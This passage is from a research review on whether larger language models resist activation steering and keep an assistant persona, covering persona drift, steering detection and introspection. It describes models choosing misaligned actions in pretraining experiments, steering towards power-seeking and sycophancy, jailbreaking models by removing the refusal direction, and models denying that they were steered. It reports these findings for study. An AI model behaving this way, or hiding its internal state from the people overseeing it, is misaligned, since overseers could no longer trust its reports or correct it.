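The result that seems to favour the hypothesis comes from Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who assigned models eight characters to play in conversation, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Six of the seven models were a smaller and a larger version from each of three families: Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion). The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from the first round to beyond the hundredth, and asked the same test questions at each point.

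The larger models lost less of their character between the first and last rounds. The effect of size remained significant in a regression that controlled for differences between model families and characters. But even the largest models drifted a long way towards their default. Across all seven models, the number of word patterns that distinguished in-character answers from default ones fell by 41%.

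Larger models reverted more slowly from Lestat to the assistant, which can count for or against the persona hypothesis. If they had a firmer assistant persona, it should have displaced Lestat sooner. But larger models may hold more firmly to whichever character the context establishes, which in an ordinary chat is the assistant. They would then be harder to steer towards cruelty in an ordinary chat, and also harder to steer towards the assistant while playing Lestat.

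It may also have little to do with character, because larger models may just be better at using distant text. The prompt describing the character came at the start, and the longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description, which is a problem of long contexts. A steering vector doesn't fade like this, because the researcher adds it at every new token.

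A model may be able to play a character convincingly while keeping much of the assistant persona. Danilov and colleagues compared Gemma 3 4B answering as itself, playing one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and writing stories. They looked for features that brought out assistant-like behaviour when amplified, and found five at a middle layer and two at a later one. These features were active when the model played a character, though less than when it answered as itself, and inactive when it wrote stories. With so few features, the evidence is slight.

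### Steered personalities in Qwen2.5

A prompt describing a character gives the model text to follow, whereas steering changes the model's computation without adding text. A larger model could therefore follow the prompt better and also be harder to steer.

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters toward ten personalities, a high and a low version of each Big Five trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For each trait, they identified one set of neurons that was more active in examples showing a lot of it and another that was more active in examples showing little. They then amplified one set and suppressed the other while the model took standard tests.

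Steering greatly changed the models' instruction-following scores at every size. On tests of reasoning and school mathematics, the effect was largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion.

Without steering, the smallest model answered only 12% of the reasoning questions and 14% of the mathematics questions correctly, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The evidence for the decline therefore comes from a single model, the one with 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues think that larger models develop more robust ways of reasoning. That explains the results better than a firmer persona would, because a persona that cancelled the steering should also have reduced the steering's effect on instruction-following.

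It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from personality. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different families, all ten personalities improved instruction-following on average and made reasoning worse. High and low extraversion changed the scores in the same direction. Much of the effect may come from disturbing the neurons at all. Altering the same number of random neurons would help test this. Because the tests measured accuracy, they don't show whether the 14-billion-parameter model still sounded extraverted while solving math problems.

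### A preference direction that personas share

A model with a settled character should have consistent preferences, but consistent preferences can still be easy to steer. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and used its choices to estimate how much it favoured each of 6,000 tasks. They then fitted a direction in its activations that predicted these preferences. On held-out tasks, the predictions correlated with the model's preferences at 0.87.

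To steer the model, they added this direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from the tokens describing the other. The added vector was at most 6% as long as the residual stream vector. Going from full-strength steering against a task to full-strength steering towards it raised the chance that the model chose it from about 1% to about 99%. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and steering with a random direction had no effect.

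The researchers derived the direction only from the assistant's choices, but it also steered the model under six prompted personas, moving the choice from about 5% to 95% on average. It weakly predicted the preferences of one persona, an evil character (a correlation of 0.24), even though that character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). Harmful tasks scored lower on the direction than harmless ones under the assistant, and higher under the evil character. The direction seems to represent something like "what the current character favours", although it predicted each character's preferences less well than a direction fitted to that character.

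The active persona can determine what a steering vector does as well as how strongly it works. In open-ended answers, the preference direction made the evil character more evil but didn't measurably change how evil the assistant was. If a larger model stays in the assistant role more reliably, the vector could affect it as strongly as it affects a smaller model and still produce no evil answers. An experimenter who counted only evil answers would then conclude that steering had failed.

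Gilg and colleagues also tested whether all the personas leaned towards a common set of preferences, as they might if a single underlying agent were playing every part. They found no clear sign of this. They fitted a preference direction in Qwen 3.5 122B too, but report steering only for Gemma, so their results can't show a trend with model size.

### How pretraining shapes the assistant

Whether larger base models should also resist steering depends on where the assistant persona comes from. Lu and colleagues steered two base models along the Assistant Axis while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to", and found that the axis promotes helpful human types. They conclude that post-training built on characters already present in the base models and added further associations, such as being an AI.

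Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable trait vectors very early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B and saw the same pattern in Apertus 8B, which had different training data. The vector for evil reached its full effect within about 12 billion tokens, but the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Experiments that vary the pretraining text can show that it affects how the assistant behaves. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each base model that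 it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

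All four models then had the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on extra examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Pretraining had a lasting effect on the assistant's character, but post-training could also override it, since the model pretrained on extra examples of bad behaviour ended up better behaved than the one pretrained on ordinary text.

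*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In them, the intended assistant commented on the text according to a written set of principles. Some models were trained on these reflections from the start of pretraining and others only near the end. After post-training, the researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that neither pretraining nor post-training had covered.

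Starting early reduced risky choices more than starting late did, by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 19 points in one with 3 billion. This is the closest thing to evidence that larger models hold a character from pretraining more firmly. But the larger model was also trained on five times as much text (500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion), which may explain the larger gain. Starting early did not improve resistance to jailbreaks more than starting late at either size.

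Training on the reflections from the start helped on the dilemmas only when the post-training examples were written in the same character's voice. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle. The model trained on the reflections from the start still cited that principle about a fifth as often as usual, while a model never trained on them didn't cite it at all. Some of the finished assistant's output must therefore have come from pretraining.

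The researchers also steered the models by removing the refusal direction from their activations. All the models became easy to jailbreak, and those trained on the reflections lost the most resistance. However, the models trained on the reflections from the start still made the best choices in the dilemmas. A persona can apparently be firm in its values but easy to steer on refusals, so a study of refusal alone could miss a difference in firmness.

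The amount of training text may matter more than the number of parameters. Yoo and colleagues measured the default persona of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The more web text there was in a language, the closer the default was to the assistant end of the English axis (a rank correlation of 0.83). Size can't explain this correlation, because all the measurements came from one model. If developers train their larger models on more text, an effect of the text could look like an effect of size.

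But the assistant direction also changes with language. The Swahili direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 to the English one, while two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.97 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). A low position on the English axis may be partly due to the model representing the assistant differently in Swahili. Languages with more web text may also have more post-training examples, so the result can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

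*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also gives a reason to expect larger models to hold the assistant persona less firmly. Aligned models that were fine-tuned further tended to revert to the behaviour they had learned in pretraining, and this tendency grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the pattern in larger models as a faster decline at first and a slower one afterwards.

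Ji and colleagues explain the reversion by the sizes of the datasets. In their simplified mathematical model, a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

loss of fit to alignment data / loss of fit to pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger, further fine-tuning undoes the alignment training about a thousand times faster. The same rule may not apply to steering, which doesn't change the weights as fine-tuning does. If it does apply, the effect of model size would depend on where the persona came from. A larger model's persona would be easier to dislodge if it came mainly from post-training, but might be harder to dislodge if pretraining had already established it.

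## Whether larger models correct themselves while they are being steered

If something pulls a steered model back to the assistant persona, then in long answers the model should start off steered and recover while the steering is still on. McKenzie and colleagues looked for this recovery, which they call endogenous steering resistance (ESR), in five chat models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They found it almost only in the largest.

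### Restarts in Llama 3.3 70B

The researchers used 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated subject. To choose each subject, they picked an SAE feature at random after removing the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers to the question. Where the features had labels, they also removed the more abstract half. They then added the feature's direction to the residual stream at one layer for every token the model wrote.

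In one example, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about calculating probability while being steered towards human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. The new explanation was much better, but it still included Snell's law, which is from optics.

Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts, with a new attempt beginning wherever the steered model explicitly said it was starting again or had made a mistake. It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it addressed the question and avoided the unrelated subject. The ESR rate is the share of all answers in which the model restarts and its last attempt scores higher than its first.

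Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of those restarts improved the answer, so its ESR rate, the share of all answers with a restart that improved them, was 3.8%. The other four models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and had ESR rates below 1%. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. Llama 3.3 70B also had the highest rate when four other models judged the answers.

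The effect doesn't depend on SAE features. When McKenzie and colleagues steered the same model with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles, the ESR rate was 3.6%, although with only 278 answers the true rate could be from 2.0% to 6.5%.

Restarts also seem to happen only within a fairly narrow range of steering strengths. Weak steering leaves nothing to correct, and strong steering makes the model repeat itself. In a test of ten strengths, restarts peaked slightly below the usual setting. The position of that peak is uncertain because it reflects only six restarts in about 226 answers (2.7%).

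### Prompts, features and training that change the restart rate

Restarts became much more common when one sentence in the prompt told the models to stop and get back on track if they noticed themselves going off-topic. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 31.7% of its answers, up from 7.4%, and its ESR rate rose to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still worked, so the instruction made the model try more often without making it better at recovering.

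The instruction had larger effects in larger models, possibly because larger models are better at monitoring what they write. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the instruction may also just make phrases like "wait, that's not right" more likely, and that smaller models may produce such phrases less readily for unrelated reasons.

The researchers also looked for SAE features involved in the restarts. They shuffled the 70-billion-parameter model's normal answers to the 38 questions so that each question had the wrong answer, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the correct and shuffled pairs. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing 26 random features with similar activity did not reduce either rate (7.9% and 4.2%).

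The features therefore contribute to restarts, but three quarters of the restarts happened without them. What the features do is also unclear. About half were more active when the answer was off-topic, and most of the rest were more active when it was on-topic. On 20 new questions, removing either group reduced restarts, which McKenzie and colleagues didn't expect. Removing all 26 features lowered the ESR rate on those questions from 5.0% to 3.8%. With fewer than 240 answers in each condition, that is a difference of about three answers, so the new questions add little support.

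Training can produce the restarts too. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write example answers containing an off-topic passage, an acknowledgment of the mistake and a new attempt. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of these examples and normal answers, training only on the correction and what followed so that the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the steered model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

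The 8-billion-parameter model evidently learned to say that it was starting again, but not to resist the steering better. This result comes from one training method, which used examples from text written without steering. Training a model while it is being steered might work better.

### A restart needs only the off-topic text

A steered model could detect that something is wrong from the change in its activations or from the text it has already written. To separate these possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of off-topic answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written under steering and gave them to the same model without steering. The model continued the text as the start of its own answer.

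| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, first 500 characters supplied | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, first 1,100 characters supplied | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, first 1,500 characters supplied | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, first 2,000 characters supplied | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, nothing supplied | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

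The unsteered model restarted even though its activations contained no steering vector to detect, so reading the off-topic text is enough to cause a restart. Steering seems to interfere with self-correction, since the steered model restarted less often and recovered less well.

The difference in restart rates may be smaller than the table suggests. The researchers needed long off-topic passages, so they left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. Leaving these out lowers the steered rate, which was 7.4% in the main experiment. The difference in how often restarts succeed doesn't have this problem, because about half of the restarts failed in the main experiment as well.

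If steering makes restarts rarer, the reason may be that a steered model treats its off-topic text as intended, because its activations agree with the text. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but Lindsey (2026) found a similar effect in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also added a vector for bread to the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

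They also ran this control only on Llama 3.3 70B, so the published results can't show why smaller models restart less often during steering. If smaller models also rarely restart when they read the same off-topic text without steering, the difference is in how the models respond to mistakes in the text and has little to do with steering. If they restart just as often as the large model, steering must suppress restarts more in the smaller models.

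### Staying on the subject afterwards

After a restart, steering still pushes each new token towards the unrelated subject. The corrected text may be enough to keep the model on the subject of the question, because it makes more text on that subject likely, much as examples in a prompt do in the belief-dynamics model. To find out how much of the recovery this explains, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 successful restarts from Llama 3.3 70B and compared three kinds of steered text. A different judge scored only how relevant each was to the question, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

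Steered answers with nothing before them scored 8.7 on average. When the researchers began the answer with on-topic text written without steering, about as long as the model's own corrected text, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The text that the model had actually written after correcting itself scored 54.5. The on-topic beginning therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement:

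(30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7) ≈ 0.47

McKenzie and colleagues think the remaining half is the main thing to explain. The model's own correction may be better context than ordinary on-topic text because it states that the previous passage was a mistake. Or the act of correcting itself may activate something in the model that counteracts the steering. The 26 features remained about twice as active after a correction as in answers that needed none, which is consistent with the second explanation, but the off-topic passage was still in the context and could have kept them active.

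Part of the remaining half probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. An answer counts as ESR only if it improved, so all 447 restarts were successful and the score of 54.5 leaves out those that failed. The score of 30.4, however, is an average over new continuations whether or not they succeeded. A fair comparison would have the model write new continuations after its own corrections and score all of them.

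### What the five models show about size

The experiment can't show whether steering has a weaker initial effect in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength separately for each feature in each model until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. If Llama 3.3 70B needed much stronger steering to reach that score, the results wouldn't show it. Matching the scores does make the experiment a better test of recovery, because all the models start from about the same level.

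The models also had different opportunities to recover, because the researchers steered the largest one at a shallower relative depth.

| Model | Layer steered | Relative depth | Layers remaining | ESR rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 62% | 10 | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | 13 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 16 | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 48% | 24 | under 1% |
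| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 41% | 47 | 3.8% |

The SAE for Llama 3.3 70B came from layer 50, which is 62% of the way through the model, as in the smaller models. The researchers steered at layer 33 instead because the results there were better quality and the restarts were easier to interpret. They suspect that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance, and they acknowledge that choosing the layer this way could bias the comparison. In Gemma 2 27B, they chose whichever of two layers had more restarts, which makes the model's low restart rate more convincing.

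The comparison is between one model and four others. Llama 3.3 70B was also released later than Llama 3.1 8B, so its post-training may differ, and the Gemma models come from another company.

Restarts at this rate would hardly change the average effect of steering anyway. Suppose every successful restart raised an answer from 30 to 100. The average score over all answers would go up by

0.038 × (100 − 30) ≈ 2.7 points

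Even if all those answers went from 0 to 100, the average would rise by only 3.8 points. With the self-monitoring prompt, the ESR rate of 14.8% would raise it by about 10 points, which would be noticeable. Restarts also can't explain the decline in the Llama 2 study, because the researchers measured the probability of an answer before the model had written anything it could correct.

The judge didn't count recoveries in which a model drifted back to the question over a few sentences without announcing it. To include these, the researchers tried a second judge that rated any shift from off-topic to on-topic text on a scale of 0 to 10, and compared its ratings with a person's on 40 answers. The person gave an average of 3.3 to the answers that the second judge rated 8 or higher. The second judge had counted answers that never went off-topic, answers written entirely in another language, and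 answers in which the unrelated subject never went away. Its ratings showed more recovery in larger models within each family, but the researchers don't rely on them.

Silent recovery therefore remains unmeasured in these five models. It could be much more common than restarts, in any of them.

The small model in *VERS*, whose steering lasted through long answers, showed no sign of silent recovery. To check this, the researcher ran the same 789 answers through the model with and without the vector, so the text can't account for the lasting effect.

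### Returning to the question or to the assistant

When Llama 3.3 70B stops writing about body positions and explains probability, it returns both to the user's question and to the role of a helpful assistant. The experiments can't separate these two changes.

Steering that changed the model's character but not the subject could distinguish between these explanations. For example, a steered model could explain how to add fractions in a contemptuous way. If an assistant persona drives the correction, the model should become polite again even though it never left the question. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this, and they list steering towards harmful content as an open question. Their filter for abstract features may even have removed some informative ones, since one of their examples of an abstract label is about the assistant turning down a request diplomatically.

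They say they used the filter because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. If so, recovery depends on an obvious mismatch between the question and the text, and a change in the model's character might go uncorrected. That would count against the persona hypothesis, but they give no figures for abstract features.

The prefilling control doesn't support the persona explanation either, because a model doesn't need a settled character to detect that a passage about sitting and lying down doesn't answer a question about probability. The persona could still affect what the model does next. A model with an assistant persona might be more likely to apologise and try again, whereas a base model might continue the odd text. All five models were instruction-tuned, so this is also untested.

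Research on user-requested corrections suggests that models follow the instruction rather than act from a fixed character. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with about 2.6 to 7 billion parameters, which each completed a sentence and then revised the result. Asking Qwen2.5 7B to make its text respectful lowered average toxicity from 0.57 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking it to make harmless text offensive raised average toxicity from 0.02 to 0.78. In both cases the request moved the activations in much the same direction as a steering vector built from toxic and non-toxic text.

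The models needed a more explicit request to become offensive than to become respectful. Without the demand for hate speech, personal attacks or profanity, toxicity in Qwen2.5 7B reached only 0.12, while the shorter request for respectful text worked as well as the long one. This looks like a default towards harmlessness that doesn't cover everything the assistant should avoid, since a short request was enough to make the same model describe immoral actions instead of moral ones. Lee and colleagues didn't look for a trend with size, and they didn't steer the models while the models revised their text.

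### Models that notice steering don't resist it better

In *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), training a model to notice steering made it less resistant to being steered, which suggests that recovery doesn't depend on noticing the steering itself.

Researchers fine-tuned seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether someone had added a steering vector and what it represented. The training used 500 concepts, along with examples that had no vector or only random noise. On 121 new concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and named 71.2% of the concepts, and none of the models reported a vector when there was none. Before training, no model had detected more than 8.1% of the vectors.

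They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, at six strengths.

| Model | Detection after training | Wrong answers caused by steering, before training | Wrong answers caused by steering, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
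| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training. One reason is that the original models tended to become incoherent under strong steering, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers made no sense, and such answers don't count as successful steering.

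The training also damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%. A model that has lost some of its knowledge and its tendency to refuse would be easier to steer whether or not it could detect steering. The results therefore show that detection didn't protect these models, but they don't show that it made them more vulnerable.

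Fonseca Rivera and Africa found a plausible reason why detecting steering does not protect a model from it. In the trained Gemma model, the layers after the point of steering gradually turned the effects of different vectors towards one shared direction, which the model used to report steering. This process does not remove the original vector's influence on the answer.

The table shows that, before training, steering produced the intended wrong answer 24.2% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 21.2% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter one. With 900 answers from each model, that three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also trained Llama 3 70B to detect steering, but didn't test how well it resisted it.

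### Whether larger models are better at detecting steering

Research on introspection tests whether models can report on their own activations without special training. Lindsey told nine versions of Claude that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their processing, then added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" and asked whether they noticed anything. Unlike ESR, this test counted an answer only if the model reported the thought and identified it before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own text.

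Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Among the other models, more capable ones did not do consistently better. Some vectors added at later layers produced something very close to ESR. For example, Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed nothing, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, called this odd and reported the thought.

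Comparing models by how often they say "yes" is risky because steering can make some models more likely to say "yes" whatever the question. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B raised its tendency to say "yes" equally for "Did you detect an injected thought?" and for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey saw no such bias in Opus 4.1.

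Models may also deny being steered when they could report it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model early in a conversation, then turned the steering off and asked whether it had been steered. The model said yes 0.3% of the time. After reading a document on how a model might have access to its earlier activations, it said yes 39.9% of the time, with false alarms below 1%.

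Hahami and colleagues avoided both problems by adding a vector to one of five sentences and asking the model to pick which one. At its best layer and strength, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, while the 3-billion-parameter model reached about 65% and the 8-billion-parameter model about 88%. When they instead asked which of two sentences had the stronger vector, Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters were right about 85, 90 and 95% of the time on abstract concepts.

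This is the clearest evidence that detection improves with size, and it comes from models at the small end of the range. But training can reverse the order. After fine-tuning on a version with ten sentences, the 1-billion-parameter Llama averaged 60.6% across layers and strengths, compared with 28.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Results for larger models don't continue the trend. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B could detect steering but that Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got better detection from Qwen 2.5 72B than from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model when both had read the document on introspection, but the document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model detected weaker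 vectors than Llama 3.1 405B did. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that none of eight open models from seven families did better than chance once the test included controls such as random disturbances of the same impact.

The models may be responding to anything that seems out of place, rather than to steering itself. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some subject but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B often reported this as an inserted thought, and it did little better than chance when the options were a change to its activations, a change to the prompt and no change. Llama 3.3 70B also restarts after reading off-topic text without any steering, which fits this explanation.

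Post-training seems to matter more consistently than size for detecting steering. Lindsey found that base models raised so many false alarms that they did no better than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that, in the OLMo 3.1 32B checkpoints, reliable detection first appeared with direct preference optimisation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues saw steering towards evil and sycophancy weaken at the same stage in a smaller OLMo model. In Gemma 3 27B, detection was best in the standard chat format, though it still worked with the roles reversed or removed. Preference training may therefore strengthen both the assistant persona and the ability to report steering. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, though, there is little reason to think that this ability makes a model harder to steer.

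## How the answer depends on what is steered and by which method

A model that is easy to steer towards one behaviour can be hard to steer towards another, and changing the method can change which of two models looks easier to steer. Studies with conflicting results about larger models may therefore each be correct for the targets and methods they tested.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours of five kinds. They built the steering vectors from contrasting prompts and added them at layer 15 of 32. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table compares steering with a prompt that told the same model what to be.

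| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | neuroticism, openness | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misalignment behaviours | sycophancy, power-seeking | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 89.1 | 51.4 |

The remaining kind, formatting habits, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing but often did worse than the prompt at capital letters.

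Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. An answer in Marie Curie's voice has to draw on facts about her life and work, and adding a "Marie Curie vector" doesn't seem to make the model recall those facts. A larger model knows more about Marie Curie, which might make her easier to imitate under steering, but greater knowledge may also be why larger Gemma 3 models were harder to steer towards a false claim about birds.

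As strength increased, the effect of steering first rose and then fell, as usual, while coherence and relevance fell from the start. Over all trials, relevance averaged 44 out of 100 with steering and about 80 with prompting.

Steering raised scores above prompting most for hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy, with a gap of more than 60 points for hallucination. An honest and harmless persona ought to resist these traits, so the result seems to be evidence against the idea that such a persona resists steering, at least in a model of this size.

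The hallucination result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model trained to be honest may not comply when a prompt asks it to make things up, so a low score for prompting could account for much of the gap between steering and prompting. Damaged models also hallucinate, so pushing the activations in a random direction might have increased hallucination too, and Bas and Novak report no such control. Steering beat prompting by only 2 points on average across the misalignment behaviours, so it must have done worse than prompting on some of them, and psychopathy was one.

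The study's sweep over steering strengths gives a different order. Archetypes and formatting habits peaked highest, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner, which is closer to what we would expect if the model's persona resisted steering. The safest finding is that public figures came last, since they did so in both comparisons. The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether resistance grows with size.

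A weak effect in a larger model could also come from a poor vector. Across the 50 behaviours, the vector's length (the size of the difference between positive and negative activations) had almost no correlation with the effect of steering (r = −0.05). Consistency seems to matter more. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering worked better when the individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations separated cleanly. A trend with model size is therefore stronger evidence that size itself matters if the vectors are equally consistent at every size.

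### Thirty-six writing styles on new tasks

A steering vector can work on the kind of prompt used to create it and fail on other kinds. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, sarcasm and bullet points, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned the layer and strength for each one to find the largest effect that left the text coherent.

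Bullet points, rhetorical questions and a formal or informal tone were among the easiest preferences to steer in both models. Rhyme, screenplays and tweets were among the hardest. The easy ones are close to what chat models do anyway and affect the whole answer, whereas rhyme depends on a few words at the ends of lines. For some preferences, success depended on the model. Emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the opposite was true of words that imitate sounds.

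Putting words in capitals for emphasis was also among the easiest preferences to steer in both models, although Bas and Novak had trouble with capital letters in the same Llama model. The two targets may not be identical, but tuning is another likely reason for the different results, because Bas and Novak steered every behaviour at the same layer.

The researchers then used the same vectors while the models summarised documents and wrote emails. Many had much less effect, especially in summaries, than on the short questions used to build and tune them. Vectors for headings and for writing in the second person transferred poorly in both models, while the one for tweets worked better than it had on the short questions. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because a different judge with a different scale rated the emails and summaries.

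Combining vectors weakened their effect further. When the researchers used two at once, the average score for the requested styles fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the combination method. When they used four, most methods left no sign of the styles.

Subbiah and colleagues say they can't tell whether the same limits apply to much larger models. Researchers comparing model sizes could easily miss these limits, because they often build, tune and test a vector on similar prompts. Such a test would show no decline even if vectors transferred less well to different prompts in larger models.

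### Equal layer numbers are not equal depths

*Look Before You Steer* reports how many SAE features could make Gemma 2 models refuse more often. The researchers selected features related to refusal and added each one's direction to the residual stream at strengths up to 20. A feature counted if it raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

At layer 20, 12% of features in the 2-billion-parameter model never reached this threshold, compared with 2.7% in the 9-billion-parameter model. This may not mean that the larger model is easier to steer, because layer 20 is more than three quarters of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers but less than halfway through the larger model's 42.

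| Model and layer | Depth | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% |

The fairest comparison in the table is between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 36 of the larger one, which are at almost the same relative depth. In this comparison, the larger model looks harder to steer. A ceiling on refusals can't explain the failures at layer 36, because nearly all the layer 20 features passed in the same model on the same prompts.

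The choice of steering strengths may still explain the failures. The researchers used the same coefficients at every layer, although the length of the residual stream vector varies between layers, and they recommend calibrating the range for each layer. The features that failed still lowered the refusal rate substantially when pushed strongly in the opposite direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large as the bigger Gemma model, every feature passed at both 47% and 72% depth.

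This test partly measures the SAE rather than the model. Features with directions close to those of many other features usually needed weaker steering. In the 9-billion-parameter model at layer 20, the neighbours of features that were easy to steer with pointed about 3.4 times more strongly towards refusal than the neighbours of the hard ones, so pushing one feature probably pushed several others too. Two models that respond equally well to steering can therefore get different results on this test because their SAEs differ.

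### Clamping and adding

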